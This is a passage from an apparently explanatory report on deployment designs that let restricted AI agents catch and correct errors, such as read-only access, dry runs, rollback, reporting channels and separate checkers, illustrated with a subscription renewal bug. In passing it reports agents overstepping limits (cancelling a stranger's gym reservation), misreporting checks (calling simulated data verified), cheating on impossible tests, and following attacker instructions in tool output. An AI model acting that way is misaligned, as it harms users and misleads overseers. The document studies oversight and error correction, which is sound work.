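The agent then learned to produce the matching signal itself, followed by a reflection or a request for advice from a knowledge base. One piece of advice was to find an egg and then clean it, instead of searching for one that was already clean. A second round of training used the agent's own wrong actions as examples of what to avoid.

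On 134 simulated household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.3% of the time with KnowSelf and used the knowledge base for only 15% of its actions. The best rival training method succeeded 78.4% of the time, or on eight fewer tasks, and methods that supplied knowledge at every step reached at most 77.6%. The smaller Gemma 2 2B used the knowledge base for 26.4% of its actions and succeeded on 79.9% of tasks.

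These results suggest that a model can learn to predict some of its own errors before acting. The labels depend on knowing the correct next step, which is easier to determine in a household game than in a billing dispute. They also reflect what the model found hard before training, and its weaknesses may change as it learns. KnowSelf doesn't give the agent the option to abstain, so it must always act eventually.

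Whether to abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct renewal is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and passing the case to a person scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, acting is worthwhile when

$$p - 9(1-p) > 0$$

that is, when p is above 90%. The agent therefore needs *calibrated* confidence, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. If it is right only 80% of the time in those cases, acting loses an average of 1 point per renewal, and the rule won't tell it to stop.

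*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and learns from new ones only when it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. Abstaining on very unfamiliar inputs protects the agent but also keeps it from finding out what it should have done. It will be no better prepared for similar inputs later unless someone gives it new evidence.

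### The errors each design can reach

| Design | Main contribution to self-correction | Errors it can reach | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | Flags unfamiliar cases and supplies a better action | Mistakes the agent would make in new situations | Mistakes the mentor shares, and new cases that look familiar |
| Training on failures and repairs | Teaches how to revise after a failure | Tool faults with a visible sign, and reasoning errors that a checker exposed in training | Plausible wrong results |
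| Taking back a draft | Lets the model revise before anything takes effect | Slips the model can recognise in its own text or plans | False beliefs that also shape the next draft |
| Practising in simulation | Provides practice at all four steps | Any error the simulator reproduces | Errors that come from the simulator's own assumptions |
| Learning when to reflect, look something up or abstain | Predicts which actions are likely to be wrong | Gaps in knowledge similar to those in training | Confident mistakes |

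The wrong joining date is hard to catch with most of these designs. The customer's case looks ordinary and the tool shows no sign of failure, so the agent has no reason to ask a mentor, take back its draft or doubt its answer. Simulation offers the best chance, because developers can make a tool return wrong dates and reward the agent for comparing them with a second source, such as the first payment. The agent also needs permission to read that source after deployment.

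A mistake in the specification, such as a test that expects the wrong renewal date, needs a different remedy, because more practice only reinforces it. A mentor who has read the contract could correct it, but only if the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues' random questions help because they don't depend on the agent having doubts. In the 2025 algorithm, the agent gets answers even when a case looks familiar, and those answers reduce the weight of every policy that chooses the wrong date.

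## Deployment designs that keep error correction under restriction

Training can teach an agent to check a joining date against a second source, but after deployment the operator decides whether the agent may open that source. Operators can grant permission to observe and test separately from permission to change things, so an agent can see more of the live system without being able to change more of it.

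### Read-only access

The mildest design gives the agent tools that can read files, logs, database rows or test results but can't change anything. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, studied an agent with only part of this access. Over ten days, Claude Code, running mostly on a DeepSeek model, diagnosed eight database incidents in a system that sends marketing messages. It could read all the code and run tests in the development environment. In production it could search only some of the logs, and a person had to run its database queries.

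Five of the incidents arose only when many processes ran at once and competed for the same data. In all five, the agent began with a wrong explanation and lacked information that existed in production. For example, when two processes blocked each other, the application's log cut off the database's report before the part that identified them. The full report was in a server log that the agent couldn't open. In the other three incidents, the agent had all the access it needed.

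The restriction sometimes led to more changes to the live system. To find out which process was holding a lock on some data, the agent had to write a diagnostic program and have the team release it to production. With read access, it could have found out with one query. Each wrong fix also went through the release process, which took about twelve minutes.

Better access would not have prevented every mistake, since the agent also made a reasoning error in four of the five incidents. In one investigation it went through six wrong explanations for slow sending, even though the setting responsible was in a file it could read. Pinto directed the agent at work, classified its errors alone and had no comparison runs, so the study identifies missing access but doesn't measure how much the access would have helped.

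The label "read-only" can also mislead an operator. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) describes a read-only sandbox for Codex that blocks writing and network access but still lets it read files outside the project. *AuthorityLens* (2026) points out that an agent is read-only only for the resources the restriction covers, so one that can't write to files may still be able to change something else. For the subscription agent, the operator would need to mask card numbers that appear in the logs as well as block changes.

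Occasionally, reading something changes it. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built an artificial time-travel game in which reading a record fixes the fact it contains, so an agent that needs to change that fact must not read the record. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read it in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. Most business records can be read without this problem, but opening a single-use login link uses it up.

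### Disposable copies and dry runs

An agent may change anything on a disposable copy, because nobody depends on the result. A *dry run* goes through planned actions without causing their real effects. Where no copy exists, a program can simulate the tools, as in *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

In Gecko, the agent first drafts a series of tool calls. Fixed rules check that each tool exists and that its inputs have the right format. A language model then checks whether the inputs make sense, invents a plausible result for each call and records what the calls would have changed. Another model call judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the agent gets feedback and tries again from the original state. Once a plan succeeds, an agent with the real tools receives it as guidance.

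On a standard test of tool use, dry runs raised GPT-4o's score from 76.9% to 84.6%, GPT-5's from 61.9% to 66.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 80.0% to 85.2%. The fixed rules caught every formatting error, but the language models that checked meaning caught only 63% to 71% of inputs with the right format but the wrong content, such as a company's name where the tool expected its stock symbol. A wrong renewal date is this kind of error, because 1 March is a valid date. The judge also approved one in eight failed attempts, even when it saw results from the real tools.

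An agent could imagine the results itself instead of using the simulator, but *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes comes from restating what the agent already knows. It also warns that an agent may trust overly optimistic simulations.

A program can also inspect a command before it runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such a checker on 9,930 commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would flag about 48 invalid and 95 valid commands out of every 1,000, so two thirds of its warnings would be false. Checking only the syntax and whether the program exists would avoid all the false alarms but catch only half of the invalid commands.

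A copy of a production system is unreliable for testing where it differs from the original. Pinto's agent could copy the volume of production data but not the many simultaneous processes and outside services that caused the faults. The test environment also ran an older version of the software. A date function is much easier to copy because it returns the same date however busy the system is.

### Actions that the agent can undo

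*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides rewinding an agent into restoring its beliefs and reversing its changes to the world. A program can always restore the beliefs by deleting the later part of the agent's context, but it can reverse the changes only in some cases.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores both. It saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier save, writes a note about what it has learned, and continues from that point with the saved files and context and the new note. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 completed a set of 82 long engineering tasks with different parts of the system switched on.

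| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Context but not files restored | 43.9% |
| Files but not context restored | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

An undo that restored only the agent's context was worse than having no undo, probably because the agent then worked from a description of the files as they were before it changed them.

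In one task, an agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote them. It recovered the originals by rewinding and kept its earlier repairs. Another agent that made the same mistake but couldn't rewind created new damaged files, which didn't match the originals.

An undo mainly makes it safer to revise, and these agents had help detecting their errors. Each time they submitted their work, a program reported the first requirement they had not met. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to detect when an agent is stuck.

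Undoing an action also doesn't correct the plan that led to it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. AgentRewind's notes address this problem, but *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that notes from an abandoned attempt may describe a state that no longer exists.

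The most serious failures involve effects outside the workspace, because AgentRewind can't reverse a network request. If the subscription agent charges a card and then returns to a save from before the charge, the customer has still paid, but the agent may lose its record of the payment and charge the card again. Even an action that seems reversible may not be. *AI Safety* describes an agent that tried to move its user up the waiting list for a gym class by cancelling a stranger's reservation. The user immediately told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

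An operator can require a recovery plan before approving an action. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps in advance and shows them to whoever approves the action. The operator can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. For example, if renewals wait in a queue until midnight, the agent can correct a wrong date before then. Working undo systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

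### Experiments that people run

When the agent can't answer a question from the records or a copy, it can design a test and ask people to run it. The subscription agent might ask an engineer to submit a subscription starting on 29 February to the bank's test server and report the renewal date the server returns.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). In tests on human liver cells, neither of the two drugs Peltz chose helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a very small sample, and Google DeepMind selected the example. Still, the tests revealed mistakes by both Peltz and Co-Scientist, even though the system had no access to the laboratory.

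The main drawback is delay. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The survey doesn't show how long a typical test waited or how much of the backlog AI caused. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI.

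Long waits can build up even if a system proposes tests only slightly faster than people can run them. If it proposes 12 tests a week and people can run 10, the backlog after half a year is 52 tests, and a new proposal waits about five weeks. Automated laboratories could shorten the queue, but Google DeepMind notes that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

Evidence can also disappear during a delay. By the time Pinto ran a query for the agent, the lock the agent was looking for could already be gone. Pinto suggests a recorder that continuously saves lock information for an agent to examine later. The bank's test server doesn't have this problem, since its answer about leap days should be the same on Monday as on Friday. The harm from waiting there depends on how many customers the service renews on the wrong date before Monday.

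### Reporting errors and asking for tools

The experiments with impossible tests showed that giving agents a way to report a problem can reduce cheating, but the error gets corrected only if someone responds to the report.

In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool had flagged a problem. In 14 more, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", but nobody followed it up. Agents often responded to a problem by changing their next step but kept the false belief behind the problem, so it returned. No response in any of the runs fully removed the error. This is less bad than it sounds, because the sample excluded any run in which a warning led to a successful repair.

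A useful report gives the suspected error, the evidence for it and the test that would settle the question, and it can also include a request for access. Pinto's agent wrote that it had no access to the production database and had already tried to get it. With a formal channel, that statement could have gone to someone able to approve a single read-only query. Pinto's team also kept a file of explanations that the evidence had ruled out, so that a new session wouldn't investigate them again, and Pinto says this remedy takes the least effort.

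Somebody has to read the reports, and people will start to ignore them if too many are false alarms. The operator also has to decide what the agent does while it waits for a response. If the agent reports a suspected leap-day error and carries on, more customers may get the wrong date. If it stops all renewals, one doubtful case holds up thousands of ordinary ones. It could instead hold only the renewals of subscriptions that began on 29 February. None of this helps with an error the agent doesn't suspect.

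### Messages that a restricted agent can use

Xu and Wu found that their agents recovered far more often when an error message named a tool the agents had. They note that the official MCP specification describes tool errors as feedback that lets a model correct itself, and that Anthropic's guide for tool developers recommends specific, actionable advice. Neither document addresses whether the agent can follow the advice.

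The wording of a message affected recovery even when both versions gave correct advice. In tests where an agent had lost a permission that a new login would restore, the agent recovered in 28% of trials when the message was "Please re-authorize to continue" and in 53% when the message named the login tool. If the operator has withheld the permission on purpose, the operator should state in the message that the limit is deliberate and name the reporting tool instead of the login tool.

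Developers can also design tools to expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Althoubi compared several ways for an agent to tell a program which part of a file to change. If the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the old text failed without corrupting the file, because the program couldn't find a match. Similarly, a tool that looks up when a customer joined could also return the date of their first payment, so that any mismatch is visible.

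Better messages are inexpensive. Xu and Wu spent nine cents using a small model to strip the advice from 949 error messages. But agents tend to follow any instructions they find in a tool's output, which is dangerous because an attacker may have written them.

### A separate checker

A second agent or an ordinary program can review the first agent's work. Since the reviewer's job is to look for errors, an operator can let it read widely without letting it change anything.

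Wang and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the error was available before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Using a language model to label the records, Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have found the error in 70 runs. They did not test this with real reviewers.

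In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several deployment designs. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible because catching 95% would cost at least $1,445. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

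With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and differences in the agents' checking explained them less well.

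With one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 percentage points, averaged over the models. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points and more consistent. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether they were dedicated agents, other programmers or the manager, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager was also unreliable. All the models came from Anthropic. The two goals conflicted, so catching more cases also meant spending more.

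This result counts against the idea that a checker needs only to observe. The reviewers, who could approve work or request changes, made little difference, while the safety lead could make changes directly. But the lead also had clear responsibility for the whole program, and Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with read-only access, so it isn't clear whether the responsibility or the ability to make changes mattered more. The lead's permission covered only a shared workspace. An operator could let a checker rewrite the date function on a copy and still require a person to release the change.

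Checkers can also reduce how many tasks a system completes. Zhuang and colleagues had a separate model review every action and reject any that seemed unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the system completed markedly fewer tasks than it did without review. A checker that uses the same kind of model as the agent may also misread the contract in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a safeguard in which fixed checks run before a model reviews a change, and the model can't overrule their rejections. For the date function, a fixed check could run it on every possible starting date and compare the results with renewal dates that a person has taken from the contract.

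### The date function under each design

An operator could combine several of these designs. The agent reads the contract and notices that it specifies 28 February, while the function returns 1 March. It rewrites the function on a copy, sets the copy's clock to a leap day and runs the tests. It then asks an engineer to try one renewal on the bank's test server. A checker that hasn't seen the agent's explanation compares the new function with the contract, and the engineer releases it. The agent contributes to all four steps of the correction without needing permission to change the live system.

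| Design | Steps it restores | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Detect and locate | The agent exposes customers' private data |
| Disposable copies and dry runs | Detect, locate, revise and confirm, as far as the copy is accurate | A fix that works on the copy fails at the bank |
| Actions with an undo | Revise, once something has detected the error | The agent repeats a payment or sends an e-mail that nobody can take back |
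| Experiments that people run | Detect and confirm | Wrong renewals continue during the wait |
| A reporting channel | Turns a suspicion into a repair by someone else | Nobody acts on the report, or false alarms hold up correct renewals |
| Usable messages | Detect and revise, for faults in tools | The agent gets around a deliberate limit or follows an attacker's instructions |
| A separate checker | Detect and confirm, and revise if it may edit a copy | It approves an error that it shares with the agent, or blocks a good fix |

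Releasing the new function doesn't help customers the old one already charged on the wrong date. The agent can find them with read-only access to the payment records, but someone with permission to move money has to issue the refunds.
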